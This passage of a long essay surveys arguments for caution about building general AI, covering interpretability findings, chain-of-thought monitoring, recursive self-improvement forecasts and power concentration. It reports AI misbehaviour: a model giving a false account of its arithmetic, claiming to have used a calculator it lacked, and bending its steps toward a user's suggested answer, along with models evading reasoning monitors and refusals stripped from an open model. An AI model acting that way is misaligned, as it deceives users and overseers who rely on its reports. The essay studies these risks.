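Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop neural networks and worked for Google until 2023, has pointed to a different contrast, in how computers and people pass on what they learn. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, and a computer can copy these exactly. What a person has learned is tied to one brain and is lost when that brain dies. People can pass on their knowledge only by getting someone else to imitate what they say and do, which Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, calls slow and painful.

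Thousands of identical copies of a network can therefore train on different data and average the changes each would make. Suppose a certain weight is 0.50 in two copies. Training on medical papers would raise it by 0.04 in one copy, and training on court judgments would lower it by 0.02 in the other. The average change is +0.01, so the weight becomes 0.51 in both. When every weight changes this way, each copy learns something from data that only the other trained on.

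In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits. The lecture notes *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation* put a spoken sentence at about 100 bits. At that rate, a trillion bits would take ten billion sentences, and a person who spoke one every five seconds without a break would need about 1,600 years. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since many of the machines' bits may be redundant and a short sentence can draw on everything the listener already knows, but the gap is still enormous.

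The method works only between copies of the same network, so rival companies' models can't merge their knowledge by averaging. Copies in public use don't normally learn from one another either. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), current models lack persistent online learning. The pooling happens during training.

Hinton's comparison supports the claim that machines could know far more than people, but it is weaker evidence that they reason strangely. In the abstract of his June 2025 Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture at the University of Bristol, he calls these systems "alien beings" but also says they understand language much as people do. He suggests that their ability to survive the destruction of their hardware "may give them a different outlook on life", which is a guess about their goals.

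### How a model added 36 and 59

Researchers can test some claims about a model's reasoning by looking inside it. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (Transformer Circuits Thread, March 2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic broke the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into "features", patterns that each tend to appear with a recognisable idea. They then traced how some features activated others.

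When the model added 36 and 59, it used two routes at once. One estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. The other route handled only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

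The researchers then asked the model how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, but the trace showed the same two routes as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while a separate part of its training shaped how it adds. The model could therefore give a false account without intending to deceive.

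The last-digit feature also appeared in text that contained no written sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped the model predict that a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to the answer.

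The two-route method is unusual, but not very alien. Many people also memorise the sums of single digits, and anyone can follow the method once they have seen it. The model's false account matters more, because people often check work by asking for an explanation. In other tests, the model's written steps for the square root of 0.64 matched its internal calculation. For the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. In another test, it adjusted its steps to reach an answer a user had suggested. A reader who saw only the written steps could not reliably tell whether they matched the internal calculation.

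### The human material inside language models

Companies first train language models to predict text that people have written, so the models don't come from a random point in the space of possible minds. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes the strongest case that this training leaves them rather human. To predict how a story will continue, a model has to represent what the characters believe and intend, so it learns to simulate many people. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which is the one users talk to.

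This account explains some otherwise puzzling results. In one set of experiments, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, and it also began to express a desire to harm people. When they changed the prompts so that users explicitly asked for insecure code, this effect disappeared. A programmer who slips security flaws into a client's code is probably malicious, while one who writes them on request for a class is not. The training seems to have changed what sort of character the model takes the Assistant to be.

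Lindsey's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku also found many human concepts. Paragraphs with the same meaning in English, French and Chinese activated many of the same features in the middle of the network. In another test, the prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain under her ribs, and the model suggested asking about disturbed vision. It had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that wasn't named in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem, so a doctor would recognise the reasoning in both cases.

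*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds "striking similarities to human cognition", but accepts that the models differ from people. It warns against concluding that a model lacks an ability altogether because it fails particular puzzles.

If Marks and colleagues are right, dangerous behaviour should come from traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. People recognise these traits, and the training text contains many examples that auditors can use to find the matching patterns inside a model. This is a serious reply to the claim that AI would be alien, but it does less to answer the claim that AI would be dangerous, since people with these traits have done great harm.

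Marks and colleagues don't know how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. They contrast their view with the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, in which the underlying network has its own aims and only plays the Assistant. They also warn that researchers may find human concepts in models mainly because those are the easiest to recognise.

### Concepts that people may not have

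Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) extend the streetlight problem in *Xeno-Interpretability*. Most researchers start with a human concept, such as refusal or deception, and look for it in the model. Their successes show that models share many human concepts, but don't show everything a model represents. Some of the distinctions a model uses might have no human counterpart.

They support this with a counting argument. They count any division of a network's possible internal states into two groups as a distinction. N states can be divided in 2ᴺ ways, so only 300 states would give more distinctions than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could write a short description of each. But as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, most of these distinctions are arbitrary and play no part in what the network does. The same count applies to a brain or a pocket calculator, so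 it can't show that a trained model has alien concepts.

Smell is a more concrete comparison. Neural networks have learned maps of odours that predict how distantly related animals respond to those odours, though people have few words for the differences the maps record. Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for similar patterns inside language models. Researchers would be able to find such a pattern repeatedly and change the model's behaviour by altering it, but they wouldn't be able to describe it in any stable way. Researchers don't yet know whether such patterns exist.

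### What behaviour can hide

Fluent language makes it easy to overlook any strangeness in how an AI thinks. People perceive a human-like mind behind human-like sentences, and may do so even when they know they are talking to a computer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, points out that similar language does not imply a similar way of thinking. The addition example shows this clearly, because the model gave a correct answer and a textbook explanation but used a different method.

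*Six misconceptions about large language models* treats "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything" as opposite errors. A model's behaviour can hint that it works differently inside. For example, models have ranked 9.11 above 9.9 despite being good at mathematics. A system with reason to conceal its goals would be harder to read, because telling people its plans would hardly help it carry them out.

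Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees AI's strangeness as a reason for caution. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September, Pachocki (2026) writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step using an immense amount of computing power, and they cannot fully describe the resulting system. He treats large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. He also argues that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence, and that an AI could become very dangerous without matching every human ability.

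Pachocki argues that because machine intelligence comes from such a different process, nobody can assume that it holds human principles by default or extends them to new situations as a person would. Developers can reward good behaviour in training, but a model may fail to apply the lesson in situations the training didn't cover. Pierucci and colleagues read his use of "alien" as mainly a point about origins and abilities, but his essay's case for caution depends more on values.

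He also identifies a weakness in relying on a human-like character. If developers take a model that appears to think well-intentioned thoughts and train it hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to bend those thoughts towards whatever achieves the objective. Like Marks and colleagues, he accepts that a model can start out with a recognisably human character, but he is less optimistic than they are, mainly about how much of that character survives further training.

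OpenAI's main way of checking has been to read a model's written reasoning, its "chain of thought". The company tries not to reward or punish what the model writes there, so that training gives it no direct incentive to hide anything. Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that the company has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. The essay gives no figures for the decline, but Pachocki has seen the company's internal evaluations and has little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

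Pachocki concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety standards are in place. He does not want OpenAI to leave the field, and he thinks the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI.

### Whether strangeness is itself a danger

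How alien a machine's goals are does not determine how dangerous they are. A sand-counting machine with no power over anything would be strange but harmless, and a dictator's goals are dangerous despite being familiar. Alien goals may also be predictable. Bostrom suggests that people could predict a superintelligence's behaviour from the goals its designers had managed to give it, from what is known of the human brain if they had copied one, or from the instrumental goals that help with almost any end. Strange reasoning can still be correct, as it is in the two-route method of addition.

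Alien thinking in an AI is harmful mainly because it makes the tests people rely on less effective. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 AI systems have a dangerous flaw, and that sound systems always pass inspection. If the flaws look familiar and inspectors catch 90% of them, ten dangerous systems pass along with 900 sound ones, so about 1.1% of the systems approved for use are dangerous. If the flaws look unfamiliar and inspectors catch only half, fifty dangerous systems pass, five times as many, and the share rises to 5.3%.

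A machine can pass a test and still fail elsewhere without concealing anything. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and infers that the learner can cope with roads that were not on the route, because experience shows that people who drive well in town can almost always recognise a lorry in the rain. The examiner has no such experience with a machine whose abilities have gaps where a person's usually do not. To be as confident in the machine, people would have to test it in many more situations or understand how it works inside.

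The argument from strangeness is therefore a better reason to delay general AI than to never build it. The argument weakens if tools like Lindsey's let researchers check what a model is doing without trusting the model's own account. If companies instead keep releasing more capable models while the written reasoning they rely on becomes a poorer guide to what those models are doing, the argument grows stronger.

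## The argument from superintelligence and runaway improvement

Some researchers are reluctant to build general AI because they doubt there would be enough time to find the mistakes in a machine's goals and learn to read its strange reasoning. They expect AI to take over the research that produces better AI, which would then do that research faster. This loop, usually called recursive self-improvement, could take AI from the level of skilled humans to superintelligence before anyone had learned to control the versions in between.

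### Good's argument

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, stated the idea more than once. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once people could use a good enough machine to design a better one. He thought the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

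*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good's better-known version of the argument, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

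The definition does not establish that anyone can build such a machine. Few people would deny that designing machines takes intellect, though making them also takes factories and experiments. The argument's weak point is the claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine might design a better one and then find that the next improvement took ten times as much work, in which case progress could slow down. The definition is also stricter than the argument needs, since a machine that surpassed people only at AI research, and not at other intellectual work such as writing novels, could start the same process.

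Good's proviso has a difficulty, because the machine would need to be docile before it had told people how to keep it that way. He did not treat this as a reason to wait. He opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) breaks the argument into smaller steps in *The Singularity*. He distinguishes human-level AI from AI+, which is more intelligent than the cleverest person, and AI++, which exceeds the cleverest person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after that, and AI++ soon after AI+, all "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents it.

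To support the claim that there will be AI, he points out that the brain is a kind of machine, so another machine could in principle match it. To get from AI to AI+, he assumes that developers will reach AI by a method they can extend. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't extend the method to produce much cleverer children. Developers can extend a computer program by improving the code or running it on better hardware.

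The step from AI+ to AI++ needs the stronger assumption that gains in intelligence bring proportional gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, capability grows more than tenfold in 25 generations. If the first gain is 10% but each later gain is half the size of the one before, capability never rises more than about 21% above where it started.

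The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and complained that he would not define AI, AI+ or AI++, in an article carried by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology. The published paper includes the comparisons with people and mice, but these don't provide a unit of measurement, so the assumption about proportional gains is hard to test.

Chalmers also allows that "before long" could mean centuries. His argument therefore supports the claim that superintelligence will come eventually much more strongly than it supports the fear of a sudden change. He includes disinclination and active prevention among the possible defeaters, so researchers who decline to build general AI could make his conclusion false.

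### Why speed matters

Engineers usually make a technology safe by finding out why it failed and changing the design, which takes time. Suppose an AI company needs four months to notice a fault, trace its cause and correct it. If a new generation of AI arrives every year, the company can fix each one with eight months to spare. But if each generation takes about 30% less time than the last, the gap between generations shrinks from 12 months to 8.5, 6, 4.2 and then 3. From then on, every new generation arrives before the company has corrected the previous one, and the new generation may have faults that the old one lacked.

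AI could also speed up the search for ways to control superintelligence. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control it. In his introduction to the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says the hope is that AI systems will solve the problem during the intelligence explosion. This plan has the same difficulty as Good's proviso, because people would have to rely on the machines' answer before they knew how to make the machines reliable.

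Christiano also doubts that a company could simply stop once it saw its models going wrong. He argues that if China stole the technology during an intelligence explosion, the company could no longer risk slowing down. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers the uncertainty about alignment reason enough for a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

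### A model of the feedback

Better AI does more research, but each further improvement takes more research to find. Whether AI research would accelerate depends on which effect is stronger. Economists have a standard growth model for this, and a simple version needs only one number.

Let S be the quality of AI software, meaning how much it achieves with a given amount of computing power, and let E be all the research effort that has gone into it so far. Let r be the number of times S doubles for each doubling of E. In suitable units,

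S = E^r, so E = S^(1/r).

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that the effort added each month is proportional to S. The growth rate of S is r times the growth rate of E, which is the effort added each month divided by the total so far. It is therefore proportional to

S ÷ S^(1/r) = S^(1 − 1/r).

Each doubling of quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r). If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much effort as the last, but the AI workforce is twice as productive, so it finishes in 71% of the time. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 8.5 and the third 6. The times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit within about 41 months. If r is 0.7, the next doubling takes 2.7 times as much effort, so even a workforce twice as productive needs about 35% longer.

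| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 7.3 months | 1.6 months | 30 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 41 months |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | 110 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | no limit |
| 0.7 | 16 months | 39 months | no limit |
| 0.4 | 34 months | 64 years | no limit |

An infinite number of doublings in 41 months is impossible, since software can't extract unlimited performance from a given computer. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) therefore lower r slightly with every doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling on software efficiency. They guess that this ceiling is from a million to ten thousand trillion times the efficiency of the first AI that can fully automate AI research, and call the distance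 to it a massive remaining uncertainty.

### What could hold r down

Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. And a thousand AI researchers working in parallel will often try the same idea, or wait for a result that only one of them can produce.

Computing power may be a tighter constraint. Researchers test an idea by training a model with it, and a larger AI workforce would have to share the same computers. Davidson and Houlden assume that extra researchers can always partly make up for scarce computing power. On that assumption, if labour and computing power count equally, a hundred times as many researchers on the same machines produce ten times as much research. But if every idea needs a week on a cluster that can run only ten experiments at once, extra researchers can't raise the number of experiments above ten a week, though they may choose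 better ones.

Training a new generation of AI can also take months, even if AI designs it quickly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of an earlier paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, accepts that both obstacles would slow progress but argues that they might not stop an explosion, because better algorithms have historically also reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs.

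Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of human researchers had grown. Software had probably improved faster, which puts r above 1. Davidson and Houlden adjusted such estimates for scarce computing power and for AI becoming smarter over time. They settled on a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%. That figure follows almost entirely from the range, because they spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, where 58% of the range lies above 1. A modest change to either end of the range could make a slowdown more likely than an acceleration.

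Both Forethought papers draw heavily on 2024 estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Yet in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that an explosion in software would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, while Davidson and Houlden expect it to last for at least several further factors of ten. The two sides share much of their data and disagree largely about how well past trends predict future progress. Computing power and the number of researchers both grew during the years the estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the added computing power. If so, r would be lower once computing power stopped growing.

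Even if r is below 1, the transition might not be gentle, because research would speed up abruptly when AI first automated it fully. Davidson and Houlden's median guess is that software would at first improve eight times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so software alone would take six years at the old speed to produce three years of overall progress. At eight times that speed, it would take nine months, even if r is exactly 1. If r is 0.7 throughout, the first year still brings nearly two years of progress, and then progress slows. Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they have little faith in the specific numbers.

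### The measurements of late 2026

According to the November update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR, the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate now doubles about every 3.6 months, or increases about tenfold each year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the most capable models can finish some tasks that take a person about a working week.

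*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The task lengths were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the doubling time.

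A tenfold increase in task length does not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. AI ability may have improved quite unevenly even when task length, measured in human time, rises smoothly.

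Results inside companies are also far less impressive than the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This may be partly because companies train models most heavily on work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that other tasks might not have seen the same speed-up. Choosing a research direction is hard to check automatically, and Newsroom America reports that METR found models worse than people at a related task, scoring philosophical arguments. If people still have to choose research directions, their speed limits how quickly AI can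 improve itself.

Another measurement is pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* because he wants developers to use loss as a shared basis for safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis of 13 of the company's models, found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast, since February.

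There are more ordinary explanations for what looks like the start of an explosion. The LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, the company solved an old problem and then quickly used computing power it already had. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test text was small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces, but he still reads the figures as further evidence of acceleration.

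Loss also doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining. It barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Loss has fallen recently, but broader indices of capability show no matching break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that some models benefit more than others from being able to write a long answer. A model that predicts text better may gain less than expected from working through a problem step by step.

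The most direct evidence about the feedback loop comes from a single company. METR investigated Anthropic in October 2026 and concluded that its AI was advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, relays these conclusions and METR's finding that no bottleneck was yet in sight. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

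In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist uses public data to suggest that Anthropic's pace of progress, which doubled in late 2025, may have increased only once rather than entered the first stage of a runaway loop. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and coding agents were then too weak to have caused the increase. Anthropic may have gained the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

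### Two forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats the METR report as its most important new evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take it to mean that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. All of the forecasters now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

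They reached these dates by several methods. Extending recent progress in research judgment in a straight line gives the second half of 2027, and projecting how much researchers say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Their full model, which allows for AI accelerating its own development, gives a median of February 2027. The methods agree fairly well, but several rely on data from Anthropic, so they don't independently confirm each other.

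The group has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of progress. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the pace predicted in their best-known scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. In August 2026, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer for November.

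Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In the November debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of a sustained intelligence explosion from software alone within three years at 10–20%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%. Erdil accepts that better AI could use a fixed pool of computers and data more efficiently, but he doubts that the gains would continue through many factors of ten and thinks the evidence is too thin to be highly confident that they would.

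The two men agreed that their probabilities were not very different, and that society needs a serious plan either way. Even Erdil's figures imply a chance of between one in ten and one in five of an explosion within three years. Anyone who considers loss of control a catastrophe could find that reason enough for caution, while someone who expects superintelligence to be benign would find neither number reassuring or alarming.

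### What the trends can and cannot show

Trend data can show that AI is improving quickly and that general AI may be near. They are much less useful for predicting whether progress would keep accelerating after AI took over the research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) finds strong new evidence that full automation is near, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion.

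According to Davidson, AI added much more research labour at Anthropic than he had expected from its gain in general ability. Progress sped up even though training compute grew no faster than before, which counts against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra computers. The speed-up does not rule out the milder view that scarce computing power would cap progress at several times today's pace, which he still considers very plausible. The value of some algorithms may also only be measurable in ever larger training runs.

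The data also come from the wrong conditions for measuring r. The model assumes that AI does all the research and the number of computers stays fixed. In 2026 people still do part of the research and companies keep adding computers, so a steady 3.6-month doubling is compatible with an r above or below 1. Even under the model's conditions, a difference in r would have little effect at first. If the first doubling took 12 months, three doublings would take 36 months with r at 1 and about 32 months with r at 1.2, and one late training run could hide that difference. A company could measure r properly only after automating its research, when each new generation of AI might already be arriving faster than people could correct the previous one.

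## Arguments that general AI is the wrong goal, and what is proposed instead

Most of the reasons for caution described so far would disappear if general AI could be reliably controlled, but some researchers would still not want to build it. Some think it is a poor goal for science. Others expect that even an obedient superintelligence would be dangerous because of what its owners could do with it, or worry that it might suffer. Several of these critics have proposed alternatives.

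### A poor goal for research

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six traps that make it hard for a field to choose good goals. The group, which includes researchers at Google, Hugging Face and universities, thinks that talk of AGI makes all six worse, though none of them began with AGI.

The first, which they call the "illusion of consensus", is that people who use the term "AGI" assume they want the same thing, although OpenAI's economic definition and the psychological ones describe different machines. Disagreement isn't harmful in itself. Researchers also disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, but they do so openly, so nobody mistakes one side's goal for everyone's.

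Vague goals also lead to bad science. One research team reported that a model showed "imagination" when it linked objects to their wider visual context, though the experiment had not measured that human faculty. Unless researchers say beforehand which results would count against their claims, they can read almost any result as a step towards AGI. The third trap is to treat a choice of values as a technical matter. Anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which abilities are worth having, and stating the definition as a formula can hide that decision.

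In a "goal lottery", a field adopts a goal because of luck or money rather than merit. For decades, the field neglected deep learning while industry invested in expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules. Deep learning took off in the 2010s partly because chips suited to parallel processing were available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see the economic definition of AGI as another product of such incentives.

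"Generality debt" takes its name from technical debt, the programming shortcuts that someone has to fix later. A developer who promises a system that can do anything can similarly put off deciding what it is for. The group counts eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including success at many tasks and success on unfamiliar data, and most papers don't specify which one applies. The last trap is exclusion. Few people outside the largest companies can afford to train the biggest models, so few have a say in what the models should do. Teachers or patients, for example, would probably not have chosen the test that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on in 2023, under which AGI would be reached when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

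Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the field to pursue many specific goals and to let more people choose them. They admit they can't rule out that AGI only needs a better definition, such as a scale of levels like the one for self-driving cars. But they object to unifying the field around one vision, which they say is usually why people adopt AGI as a goal.

This is a good argument about how a scientific community should set its priorities, but a weaker one against building AGI, because a company with a confused aim can still build a very powerful machine.

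In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that general AI is too vaguely defined to be tested for safety. Engineers test a product under standard operating conditions, they write, and a system meant to work in any environment has none. A hospital can test a mammogram-reading program on a known group of patients and count its mistakes, but nobody can design an equivalent test for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

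Like other researchers who study present harms, Gebru and Torres also complain that talk of AGI, whether hopeful or fearful, distracts from problems such as discriminatory software and badly paid data work. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this complaint in survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants who read about catastrophic risks from AI became more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms. This is evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one thing at a time, but the experiments didn't test how lawmakers or funders divide their time and money, which are more limited.

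### Dangerous even when it obeys

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, thinks the debate about AI has focused too much on control. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give to whoever used it. Even if every superintelligence did exactly what its owner asked, some owners would ask for terrible things.

His example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training. Its leaders made chemical and biological weapons to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted, and killed dozens of people, far fewer than they intended. Groups like this have usually lacked competence, which a superintelligence could give them.

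A company can train its model to refuse such requests. Nielsen doubts that refusals would hold for long, because the understanding needed to make medicines can also be used to cause disease, and some developers will want a model with no limits on what it can find out. Militaries are unlikely to accept such limits. Refusals are also cheap to remove. A team that included the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model, which then gave far more help with dangerous pathogens.

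Nielsen's fear depends on what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. Nobody knows of one. He offers fire as a counterexample to many people's feeling that such a technology must be impossible because great destruction ought to take great effort. One person can start a deadly fire at no cost. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection, roughly five times the $55 billion it still lost to fire. A technology much more destructive than fire, and as easy to use, might overwhelm any affordable defence.

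Nielsen thinks the best objection is that societies deal with new dangers as they appear. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and watch known extremists, with help from AI. He accepts that this approach has worked for thousands of inventions and will work for early AI, but doubts that institutions could adapt to a sudden jump in capability. Scientists have sometimes acted before a danger arrived. In 2024, some researchers publicly abandoned their work towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. That is encouraging, but mirror bacteria, unlike AI, had no industry behind them.

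Nielsen also argues that alignment research can make matters worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer. Paul Christiano developed the method in the mid-2010s to improve safety. It later made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience, and ChatGPT's success helped to start a race to build superintelligence. Nielsen fears that much of the alignment work inside OpenAI and Anthropic has raised the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster, though he says he has never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

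This argument needs an estimate of how much sooner superintelligence will arrive because of such work, and Nielsen doesn't give one. Companies had strong reasons to make chatbots usable and might have found another method within a year or two. His colleague Steve Byrnes objected that if one superintelligence ends up dominating all the others, the outcome depends entirely on its alignment. Nielsen replies that companies will pay for alignment anyway, so a researcher can do more good by working on governance or public defences, or by helping to slow development down. His reply is convincing for the kinds of alignment that customers notice. But companies have much less commercial reason to look for hidden goals in a model that already behaves well, so research on those goals may remain scarce.

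### Concentrated power

Keeping superintelligence away from dangerous people would leave it with a few companies or governments. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre considers this dangerous even if the machines are perfectly loyal. Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies.

Part of the danger is economic. Aguirre cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators in which automation at first raises both productivity and wages. An accountant whose software does half the work can serve twice as many clients. Past a certain point productivity keeps growing but wages collapse, because the software can do all the work without the accountant. The income then goes to whoever owns the machines. People whose labour nobody needs can't go on strike, and a government that doesn't depend on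 their taxes has less reason to listen to them.

The other part is military. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*, lists four ways a race to AGI could end: the competitors agree or are forced to stop, one wins and disables the rest, they destroy each other's capacity to continue, or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. A country that sees a rival about to win expects to lose its independence, so it has a motive for sabotage or war before the rival finishes. Better control of AGI doesn't remove this motive, because an AGI that reliably obeys its government is a better weapon than one that doesn't, and so gives other governments more to fear.

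Developers could spread the power more widely by publishing their models for anyone to run, but then anyone, including Nielsen's cultists, could remove the safeguards and use the models to do harm. Aguirre calls this an "acute tension". He suggests public and non-profit developers, national funds that hold shares in AI companies, and assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. These might work for today's AI, but nobody has tried them on a machine that could disarm a rival state. Nielsen expects that several parties will build superintelligence unless one of them first achieves "totalitarian dominance". If he is right, obedient superintelligence would leave power either concentrated in one party or spread among several, and both outcomes are bad. The only ways to avoid them are to not build the machine or to invent much better government first.

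### Minds that might suffer

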